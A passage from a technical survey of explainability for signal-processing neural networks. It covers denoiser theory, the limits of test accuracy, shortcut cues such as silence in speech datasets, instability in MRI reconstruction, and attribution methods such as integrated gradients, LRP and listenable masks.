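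Other work supports the emphasis on patches. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that different denoising networks depart from the ideal denoiser in similar ways, and that averages over patches match the networks better than the ideal denoiser does over much of the noise range. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) reviews a sufficient condition for a local rule to be good enough. The condition is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. A denoiser can safely ignore the distant parts of a noisy image if they add little to what the patch already reveals about a pixel. Conditional mutual information is very hard to estimate directly, so the paper proposes measuring a related gap in trained models instead.

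Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, extended the formula from image generation to signal processing tasks, including denoising, filling in missing pixels, deblurring, and reconstructing magnetic resonance scans from incomplete measurements. The formula matched the outputs of trained networks to at least 25 decibels, a typical difference of at most about 6% of the full brightness range. Networks with three different architectures converged to nearly the same solution. The formula matched the networks best where the training set contained many similar patches.

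Their formula also resembles a designed filter called non-local means, an older denoising method that replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings elsewhere in the same image. Nguyen and colleagues describe the trained networks as a version of this method that takes the similar patches from the training set. For an engineer who knows non-local means, this description may be more useful than any plot of weights. It also helps the engineer find the cause of a wrong output, since errors are likely where a texture has no close match among the training patches.

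### Where the reading breaks

The first difficulty is the number of regions. Narwaria's ReLU network has three units that can be on or off, so an engineer can check every possible pattern in a few minutes. One of the denoisers in the study by Mohan and colleagues has 20 layers with 64 channels each. By a rough count, it contains nearly two million ReLUs when it processes an image of only 40 by 40 pixels, so the number of conceivable patterns is 2 to the power of nearly two million. Most of them can probably never occur, but the rest are still too many to list.

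Multiplying out the network for even one region makes the description longer. The Jacobian for that small image has 1,600 rows of 1,600 weights, or 2.56 million numbers, while the network has roughly 700,000 parameters. Researchers therefore look at a few rows or the largest singular values, and base their general statements on a sample of images. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local" because small changes in the input switch some units on or off and change the matrix.

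Narwaria is right that a few weights can look meaningless, but his own example becomes clear after four multiplications, while the big denoiser does not. The larger the network, the more cases an engineer would have to cover before promising how it behaves on an untried signal.

Reading a network as a filter works less well for classifiers than for denoisers. The formula A(x)·x + b(x) applies to a speech recogniser built from ReLUs and weighted sums, as far as the scores it computes for each word. The row for "ship" minus the row for "chip" gives a weight for every point of the spectrogram. The spectrogram values multiplied by these weights, plus the difference in constants, add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. A denoiser's row can be judged as an average of pixels because its input and output are both pixels. A word score has no such relation to sound energy, so the classifier's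 row is not a filter in this sense, and there is no Wiener filter to compare it with. In addition, the part of a score that comes from b(x) cannot be attributed to any part of the recording.

Users of a recogniser usually want to know how the sound would have to change for the answer to change. A realistic change from "chip" to "ship" may cross a very large number of regions, and the matrix for the "chip" recording is only guaranteed to hold up to the nearest boundary of its region. Gradient-based attribution starts from the same derivatives, so it has the same limitation.

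The deepest gap is in explaining how the network comes to use one matrix rather than another. A(x) describes exactly what happens to an input after the units have switched on or off, but it does not explain the switching. In the denoisers, the switching makes the averages follow edges, so much of their performance depends on it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues presume that the ripples come from convolution, whose natural patterns are sinusoids, and that the adaptation to contours comes from the ReLUs. They do not work out the details or define the family of patterns mathematically.

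The patch formula partly fills this gap because it gives the output for every input with no reference to units. But it needs the whole training set, and even when the formula and the network produce closely matching images, their local filters may not match closely.

This explanation also depends on convolution. Many current image models include attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a ready-made model of this kind, the median r² was about 0.77, against 0.48 for the formula for pure memorisation. Patches therefore still explained a good deal, but the network often turned an incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object, and nobody could derive how it did this. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for the ripples in convolutional networks, but transformers,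 which are built around attention, did not appear to produce them.

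## What test accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Before putting a network into use, most engineers run it on signals held out from training and count the errors, and few read its weights. The test gives good evidence about one quantity, the average loss on signals like those in the test set. Much of the disagreement over explainability is about how far engineers can rely on that number alone.

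### What a held-out test estimates

A test set has n signals, x₁ to xₙ, with desired outputs y₁ to yₙ. The loss ℓ measures how wrong each output is, and the test score is the average

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average loss on the test set estimates the expected loss, which is the average loss of the network f over an endless supply of signals from the same source. The estimate is fair only if each test signal is drawn independently from that source and nobody has used the test set to choose or adjust the network.

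Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 3,000 test words without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for p = 0.1% and smaller for any larger p. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For n error-free trials, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The engineer can calculate this limit without knowing how the recogniser works, which is the main attraction of testing.

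The 3,000 trials must be independent. If the words come from 30 speakers and the recogniser tends to fail on whole speakers, for example those with a certain accent, the engineer has in effect only 30 trials. A test with no errors then shows only that the recogniser fails on fewer than about 10% of speakers. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, found a similar problem in GTZAN, a popular collection of 1,000 music excerpts. When they removed 70 repeated or distorted recordings and kept artists from appearing in both the training and the test set, the classifiers they were studying scored lower.

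The limit also holds only for the mix of signals in the test. Suppose the recogniser gets every whispered word wrong, and one word in 2,000 at the source is whispered. There is a 22% chance that the test contains no whispered words. In a library where people whisper half of what they say, the same recogniser would get at least half the words wrong. Narwaria's ReLU network also has a fault that its test did not cover. It scored well, yet it returns zero for every pair of negative samples.

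A cue unrelated to the task can also raise the score if it occurs in both the training and the test data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that test sets often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) created such a correlation on purpose by adding coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC is the probability that a random happy recording gets a higher "happy" score than a random recording of another emotion. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the network with coughs in its data was much better at recognising happiness.

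### Music classifiers and the "horse" test

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Controlled experiments, published in 1911, showed that it was responding to involuntary cues from its questioners. Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, proposed similar experiments for music software. He uses "horse" to mean a system that appears to solve a problem but doesn't. The test is to change something in the recording that should not matter for the task and see whether the system's answer changes.

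In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) tested two classifiers, neither of them a deep network, that sorted the GTZAN excerpts into ten genres with accuracies of about 78% and 82%. He took a Western swing song that both classifiers called country and filtered it by switching narrow frequency bands on or off. The change was often barely noticeable, and people easily recognise country music even on a cheap radio. Yet by choosing suitable filters, he got one classifier to assign the song to each of the ten genres and the other to eight of them.

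Sturm also used the classifiers to pick out random combinations of instrument loops that they rated as highly typical of each genre. Twenty listeners, who had all just identified ten real excerpts correctly, heard 20 of these pieces. On average they named the intended genre for 1.85 of them, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) examines a deep network that labelled ballroom recordings with one of seven dances and got 190 of 206 test recordings right. The collection was meant to test how well systems recognise rhythmic patterns. Sturm stretched or shortened each correctly labelled recording in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the network changed its answer. Tempo changes of at most 6% reduced accuracy to chance. Pitch changes of up to 16% made little difference.

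The network evidently relied on tempo. At about 130 beats a minute, it labelled every cha-cha, jive and tango in the test set as tango. When Sturm gave it bursts of noise with every third burst stressed, as in a waltz, its output did not particularly favour "waltz". Relying on tempo works on this collection because each dance has its usual tempo, and competition rules prescribe narrow ranges.

The 6% result is a worst case, since Sturm kept changing each recording until the network failed. When he instead applied a range of tempo changes of up to 15%, the network still labelled about 47% of the cha-chas and 66% of the waltzes correctly. Tempo is also a real property of dance music. Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* concedes that a "horse" may be all that an application needs, which might be true of a program that sorts competition recordings.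 The test score doesn't show whether the program will also work for a live band that plays a little fast.

A classifier's use of inaudible cues is harder to justify. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues found that some successful genre classifiers used content below 20 Hz, which people cannot hear. When the researchers weakened that content, the classifiers got fewer labels right.

### A source tag and a stretch of silence

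*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older image classifier based on hand-made features, using a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their average precisions on horses were almost equal, at 81.60% and 80.45%. A method that marks the pixels that contributed to each prediction then showed that the older classifier often relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

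The researchers checked this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture that the older classifier had got right, that classifier missed the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The tag can't explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had none. The older classifier used other evidence for those, including horses with riders and the hurdles at show-jumping events.

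The deep network had also learned to use a faulty cue, the borders that the researchers had added to some pictures. It accepted only square pictures, so they had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue borders. Changing the way the borders were filled strongly affected the network's answers.

The best-known case in speech concerns detectors of synthetic voices. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that genuine recordings in the leading benchmark, ASVspoof 2019, tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silence. The researchers trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. This is the error rate when the detector is set so that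 the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of genuine recordings it rejects. Guessing gives 50%.

They then tested a much stronger detector on recordings with the silences trimmed, and its error rate rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Trimming also makes the recordings unlike those the detector was trained on, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the detector had relied on silence. But detectors of the same design, trained on trimmed recordings as well, still had an error rate of about 27%, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason for the increase.

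Müller and colleagues point out that silence can be a legitimate clue, because a synthesiser may fail to imitate the faint background noise of a real room. The length of the silence is a poor clue, since a forger can add half a second of it. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) retrained detectors on speech without silence and found much lower error rates on the development data, but the detectors still struggled with unfamiliar kinds of fake speech.

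### Diagnoses from silence

The same thing has happened in research on medical diagnosis. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports 97.2% accuracy on the Pitt corpus, a collection of recorded interviews. Results on comparable collections were only 78% to 81%, which made the researchers suspicious. Their experiments with the silent parts of the recordings suggested that the models were using background noise and other recording conditions.

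Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for the effect in five other collections. They used a voice detector to cut out the speech, joined the remaining pieces together, and trained a classifier on these "silences" alone. Their measure was the weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. These are the results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network:

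| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The classifier detected dysarthria slightly more accurately from silence than from speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording was made. It succeeded using silence, which shows that silence carries a good deal of information about the room and the equipment. If patients and healthy speakers are recorded in different rooms, a classifier can tell them apart using only the silence.

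The evidence varies in strength. A fifth of the TORGO speakers is three people, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 means little. In DAIC-WoZ, about 76% of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with that mix. The 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that either silence or speech reveals depression. In the two Parkinson's collections, speech clearly helped. The voice detector may also miss breathing and faint sounds, which illness could affect. The study does establish that scores on full recordings cannot, by themselves, show that a classifier has learned the signs of a disease.

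### Instability and invented detail in reconstructed images

Classifiers can rely on the wrong cue. Networks that reconstruct images can instead show details that don't exist or omit real ones. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies of the body's tissue, and a program computes the picture from them. Measuring fewer frequencies shortens the scan, but the program then has to fill in the missing data.

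A scanner records Ax plus noise, where x is the true image and A is the linear operation that turns it into measurements. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, some nonzero patterns z satisfy Az = 0. Adding such a pattern to the image doesn't change the measurements, so any information about the pattern has to come from assumptions or training data.

The two-tap average is a simple example of the same difficulty. It removes a 4,000 Hz tone completely, so its output can't show whether the input contained one. Suppose an engineer trains a network to undo the filter, using recordings in which a 500 Hz tone always comes with a 4,000 Hz tone. The network will learn to add the high tone whenever it detects the low one. This will work perfectly on test recordings that also pair the tones, but where the low tone occurs alone, the network will add a high tone that wasn't in the input. Undoing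 the filter is also unstable at frequencies that it nearly removes. A 3,900 Hz tone keeps about 4% of its amplitude, so restoring it means multiplying by about 25, which also multiplies any noise at that frequency.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, tested six published networks for MRI and X-ray tomography. They searched for the tiny input changes that would do the most damage, and found some that were almost invisible but produced severe artefacts in the reconstruction. When they inserted small details, such as letters and card symbols, as stand-ins for a tumour, some networks blurred or lost them. Some networks also produced worse images when given more measurements than they were trained with. The severity of these problems varied considerably between networks.

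Tests with random noise are unlikely to reveal that a network is highly sensitive to one particular change in its input. Suppose the input has 100,000 dimensions and the network's Jacobian at some input strongly amplifies changes in only one direction. Random noise is spread over all the directions, so typically only about 1/√100,000 of its size, or 0.3%, falls along that one. A deliberate search can find a disturbance of the same size that lies entirely along that direction, which makes the effect about 300 times larger.

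Genzel, Macdonald and März replied in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, first released in 2020. They argued in part that a worst case means little without a comparison. They ran the same kind of search against total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few changes in brightness and has proofs of its stability. Their networks withstood the worst disturbances about as well as the classical method did. The networks had standard architectures and no special defences, but noise was added to the measurements during training. Training on noiseless simulated data made networks more fragile.

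Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared classical methods with trained networks in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. Both were vulnerable to deliberate disturbances, and both lost about as much quality when the scans came from a different source. Methods with better overall scores also recovered small details better.

Antun's side has since moved the argument from particular networks to reconstruction in general. *The Troublesome Kernel*, which Gottschling, Antun, Hansen and Adcock published in *SIAM Review* in 2025, proves limits that hold for any method. A simple version takes two lines. Let two images differ by D, while their measurements differ by only a small amount δ. If a method reconstructs both with an error of at most ε, then a change of δ in its input moves its output by at least D − 2ε, so

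sensitivity ≥ (D − 2ε)/δ

When two clearly different images give almost the same scanner measurements, a reconstruction method must either be very sensitive to small changes in the measurements or get at least one of the images wrong. Gottschling and colleagues argue that ordinary training can encourage these problems, because it rewards accuracy on such images.

The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Genzel and colleagues showed that deep networks are not inevitably unstable, and the theorem applies to classical methods as well. The theorem does not establish how often real scans come close to the dangerous pairs. Networks can also invent detail without an adversary. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition on brain scans, radiologists found false blood vessels in some reconstructions, as Muckley and colleagues reported in 2021. An engineer who buys a network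 therefore still has to test it, including for small structures that hardly affect an average over pixels.

### Equal scores and different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) argues that an engineer's choice between networks with the same score can matter. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

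The two-tap average illustrates the problem. Suppose an engineer tests filters meant to imitate it only on 20 Hz tones of amplitude 1, sampled 8,000 times a second. Neighbouring samples are then almost equal, so any two weights that add up to one give nearly the right output. The filter 1.5x[n] − 0.5x[n−1] has a mean squared error of 0.00012 on these tones, about the same as Narwaria reported for his networks. But it doubles the amplitude of a 4,000 Hz tone, for which the true average outputs zero.

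D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day, and a fraction γ of the infected recover each day. Early case numbers grow roughly as e^((β−γ)t), so they determine only β − γ. The (β, γ) pairs (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) therefore fit an early outbreak equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 9% with the first pair and 30% with the second.

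Deep networks can fit the same data in many different ways. In one study, researchers trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs and changed only the random numbers used in training from one run to the next. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set. Their accuracies differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and nobody could have used the ordinary test scores to tell which networks would do better there.

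The dysarthria classifier of Jouaiti and Ma may be a small example of this. With one set of acoustic features, it scored 0.82 and depended mainly on loudness, which varies with distance to the microphone. After the researchers equalised loudness and retrained it, the classifier scored 0.83 and depended on other features.

Underspecification varies in degree, however. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two face denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, and the two networks computed nearly the same function. An engineer can check for underspecification by training several networks with different random numbers and comparing their outputs on unusual signals. If the outputs differ, the training data did not determine how to process those signals. Agreement is less conclusive, because all the networks may have learned the same wrong cue, as Müller's detectors seem to have done.

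### The case for relying on validation

None of this shows that explanations would serve better. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, London thinks explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. Insisting on explainable systems could harm patients if those systems are less accurate.

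In medicine, too, a persuasive mechanism can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs corrected the signal on the electrocardiogram.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) extend the argument to individual patients in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of the lung, but it doesn't show what the network detected there or whether that was a good reason for the diagnosis. Doctors tend to supply a sensible reason of their own. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot reassure anyone that a particular decision is right, and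 they recommend thorough validation instead. They still consider explanations useful for checking a system across many cases, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

This is a strong case, and the failures described above weaken it less than they might seem to. London defends testing a system under the conditions in which people will use it, with outcomes that matter to them. The spoofing benchmark and the music collections were convenient sets of recordings, split into training and test sets. A drug trial randomly assigns similar patients to the drug or a placebo, so that only the treatment differs systematically. Few speech collections control the room and the microphone nearly as carefully.

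The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a network's input passes through microphones, codecs and software that manufacturers replace without telling anyone, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same compound wherever someone takes it. A careful validation can therefore go out of date even if the network stays the same.

### What broader tests catch and miss

The most direct improvement is to test on signals from another source. This is how the Pitt corpus came under suspicion, and it exposes a model's reliance on any cue that the new source lacks. On the spoofing benchmark, one of Müller's detectors, trained on randomly chosen 2.4-second pieces, had an error rate of 1.66% on the development data and 24.68% on the final evaluation data, which included other methods of faking speech. But a new source only helps if it lacks the misleading cue. If two hospitals both record their patients in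 the clinic and their healthy volunteers at a university, the place of recording will reveal the diagnosis in both sets of data.

A controlled intervention changes only one property of the input. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on sounds paired with a misleading background, such as birdsong with wind, and then tested them with and without the background. For four of the five pairs, performance dropped significantly without it. The fifth pair, dogs and clocks, showed no sign of a shortcut, so a correlation in the training data does not prove that the network uses it.

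*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) applies the same idea to models that describe videos. In ordinary clips, a dog seen barking is also heard barking, so a model can describe the sound from the picture. Such models may give nearly the same description after the soundtrack has changed substantially. Testing on unaltered videos would not reveal this, however many were used.

Engineers can only test interventions they can list, and the list grows quickly. Ten properties of a recording with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations. Showing that the error rate is at most 0.1% in each would take about 29 billion recordings, all processed without error. Engineers therefore test the combinations they consider likely or dangerous, and nobody had considered the blue borders of aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the borders when they examined the highlighted pixels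 by eye, and found them only after a program had sorted the highlighted regions into groups.

Knowing something about how a system works can reduce the number of properties to test. Sturm analysed how the software measures sound before he altered the ballroom recordings, and he expected changes of pitch to have little effect. That left timing to investigate, and a few experiments with tempo were enough.

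## Tracing an output back to parts of the signal

Attribution methods explain a single output, such as the recogniser's "ship" for "chip", by scoring each part of the input, usually each sample or each point of the spectrogram. The score measures how much that part contributed to the output, but the definition of "contributed" varies between methods.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when the input value xᵢ changes slightly. It is an entry in the same Jacobian that describes a denoiser as a local filter.

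The gradient can miss the cause of an output entirely. Suppose a detector adds the energy in two frequency bands, and its output levels off at 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 1. Both derivatives are zero because slightly changing the energy in either band leaves the output at 1. But if neither band had any energy, the output would be 0.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, compare the input with a baseline x′, such as silence. A program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

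IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, starting from silence, the total energy at point α is 2α. Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so they average 0.5. The scores are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the output. This is no accident. At each small step along the line, the gradient times the step is the change in the output, and adding up all the steps gives the whole change:

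Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Researchers call this property completeness. It holds for any baseline, but the scores depend on which one the engineer picks. With the baseline (1, 0), the detector's output is already 1 at the start and stays there, so both scores are zero. Silence is a natural baseline for a waveform, where it is a row of zeros. In a spectrogram measured in decibels, zero does not represent silence, so the engineer has to choose the baseline more carefully.

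### Relevance propagation on two units

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output and works backwards. The output's relevance is its own value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they sent it. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight that connects it to unit j, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Take a network with two hidden units and the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1:

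h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1

y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output's relevance of 5 splits into 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. Unit h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so its relevance splits into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Unit h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1. Its relevance is twice that sum, so x₁ gets 2 · 2 = 4 and x₂ gets 2 · (−1) = −2. In total, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets −1, which again add up to 5.

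Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the same scores here, and so do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. This is because the network, like the denoisers without additive constants, has the same gradient all along the line from zero to the input. In other networks, the methods can give different scores.

LRP also has several rules. A common one, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions. All of h₂'s relevance then goes to x₁, so the total for x₁ becomes 4 and the total for x₂ changes from −1 to +1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, so the negative score described its effect better. Both sets of scores add up to 5, so a correct sum is rather weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

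### From samples to frequencies

Highlighted samples in a recording are harder to interpret than highlighted pixels in a photograph, because a person can see that the pixels belong to a dog's ear, for example, while each sample is just one voltage among thousands. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises the frequency of a sine wave, where it makes no difference which peaks or troughs are highlighted.

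A detector simple enough to calculate by hand has the same problem. It takes 800 samples, a tenth of a second at 8,000 samples a second, multiplies them by a 1,000 Hz cosine and adds up the products:

f(x) = Σ x[n] · cos(πn/4)

Because the detector is linear, LRP and integrated gradients with silence as the baseline both give sample n the score x[n] · cos(πn/4). If the input is also cos(πn/4), the scores are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, repeating throughout the recording. They add up to 400, so no sample contributes more than 1/400 of the total.

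Adding a 2,000 Hz tone five times as strong leaves the output at 400, because the products of the new tone and the cosine sum to zero. But the scores in each group of eight samples become 6, 0.5, 0, 0.5, −4, 0.5, 0, 0.5. The two largest in magnitude, 6 and −4, come mostly from the new tone, even though it has no effect on the output.

The remedy is to carry the relevance one step further back, from the samples to the sinusoids that add up to them. If xₖ[n] is the contribution of frequency k to sample n, the LRP rule gives that frequency

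Rₖ = Σₙ (xₖ[n] / x[n]) · R[n]

Programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. For the detector, R[n]/x[n] is cos(πn/4), so the sum is 400 for 1,000 Hz and 0 for every other frequency, including the loud one.

Vielhaben and colleagues trace a trained network's output to frequencies in the signal by adding a "virtual inspection layer" before the network's first layer. It consists of a Fourier transform, which turns the samples into frequencies, followed by its inverse, which turns them back. The two cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same and it needs no retraining. The frequencies between the two transforms can then be scored as inputs. If the transform is instead applied to short overlapping pieces of the signal, the scores fall on a spectrogram. The idea doesn't depend on LRP, and *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that integrated gradients computed directly on frequencies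 are equivalent to an inspection layer for the Fourier transform.

### Signals with a known answer

To check the scores, Vielhaben and colleagues made artificial signals from sinusoids and noise and trained a small network to report which of four particular frequencies were present. The network was right at least 99.7% of the time, so they assumed that it used those four frequencies. With little noise, 94% of the positive relevance from LRP fell on them, compared with 51% for plain gradients. With strong noise, the shares were 80% and 46%.

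Spectrogram scores were worse. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, only 36% of the relevance fell on the right frequencies, because short windows cannot separate frequencies that are close together. The blur in such a map comes from the short windows rather than from the network.

The test can't rank the better methods because the network was so nearly linear that LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all got the same results. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues ran a broader benchmark on artificial time series with several types of network, and found that common attribution methods did not reliably find which features mattered at which times. Passing a benchmark like this shows only that a method works on signals of that kind, though failing it makes the method hard to trust elsewhere.

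Vielhaben and colleagues then introduced a deliberate flaw into a real task. They used AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 spoken digits that Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) describe in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to the spoken zeros. When recordings of any digit contained that noise, the trained network labelled 98% of them as zero. The relevance scores for individual time samples showed little except that the quiet stretches before and after the word had become relevant. On the frequency axis, the relevance was clearly concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz.

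Their second case is less certain. In a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy, frequency zero (the average level of the signal) had the highest relevance for 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned an irrelevant cue, because cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the waves. But each recording holds a single beat padded to a fixed length, so the average may partly reflect how long the beat lasted. A first test would be to shift the whole signal up or down and check whether the diagnosis changes.

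Frequencies aren't always the right unit to score. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) discusses two methods, FreqRISE and FLEXtime, that score frequencies by hiding some of them. FreqRISE needs many trials and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime learns which bands of a filter bank to keep, but cannot show when in the recording they mattered. For speech, *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) scores whole words, partly because scores for fixed slices of time can depend on slice length.

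### Explanations to listen to

Most people can't read a spectrogram, even when a program highlights it well. In *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) therefore turned heat maps into filters that keep the parts of a recording that led to the network's decision. One of their heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient.

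Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, start from a way of taking sounds apart. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a spectrogram X as a product:

X ≈ W · H

Each column of W is a spectral pattern, such as the harmonics of one note, and the matching row of H gives its strength at each moment. Neither W nor H contains negative numbers, so patterns add up without cancelling and tend to correspond to parts of the sound. Parekh and colleagues learned 100 patterns for ESC-50, a set of 2,000 short recordings of everyday sounds in 50 classes.

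They then kept the trained classifier fixed and trained a second network, the interpreter, to output H from the classifier's hidden activations. The training mainly aims to make W · H reproduce the spectrogram and to make a single linear layer, applied to a time average of H, reproduce the classifier's answer. A pattern's relevance to a class is its average strength times its weight in that layer. To make the explanation audible, a program converts the most relevant patterns back to sound, using the phases from the original recording.

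Removing the selected patterns lowered the probability of the predicted class by a median of 0.113, while removing the same number of random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. The selection is therefore far better than chance, though the classifier must have had plenty of other evidence in a typical recording. However, the interpreter's top class matched the classifier's on only 65.7% of the test recordings. For the remaining third, the explanation comes from a model that would have chosen a different class. A variant raised the agreement to 73.3%, and *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) extends the approach to classifiers that are interpretable by design.

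Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, do without a dictionary. Their method, L-MAC, trains a decoder that reads the classifier's hidden activations and outputs a mask M, which selects points of the spectrogram. Leaving out the weighting factors, the decoder learns to minimise

L(f(M ⊙ X)) − L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X)) + size of M

Here ⊙ multiplies point by point, and L is small when the classifier confidently gives its original answer. The classifier should therefore give the same answer from the part inside the mask, but not from the part outside it. Many classifiers work on a compressed spectrogram that can't be turned back into sound. Paissan and colleagues apply the mask to an ordinary spectrogram, so people can listen to the selected part.

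They compared the methods on everyday sounds mixed with a voice reading aloud:

| Method | Recordings where the selected part alone raises confidence | Average confidence lost with the selected part alone | Drop in class score without the selected part | Same answer from the selected part alone | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 70.8% | 2.7% | 0.33 | 83% | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.4% | 13.5% | 0.28 | 73% | 0.22 |
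| Listen to Interpret | 1.8% | 29.5% | 0.15 | 18% | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4% | 25.7% | 0.11 | 25% | 0.00 |
| Selecting everything | 0% | 0% | 0.35 | 100% | 1 |

Selecting the whole recording (last row) explains nothing, but it scores best on three of the four measures of faithfulness. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is useful. L-MAC's results are impressive because it scores nearly as well while selecting very little of the recording.

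L-MAC's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret, partly because Paissan and colleagues trained it on almost the same quantities that the table reports. Integrated gradients also produce scattered scores that weren't designed to be used as a mask, and keeping only the highest ones leaves hardly any sound. The classifier then has to label something quite unlike a recording, so a wrong label may be weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

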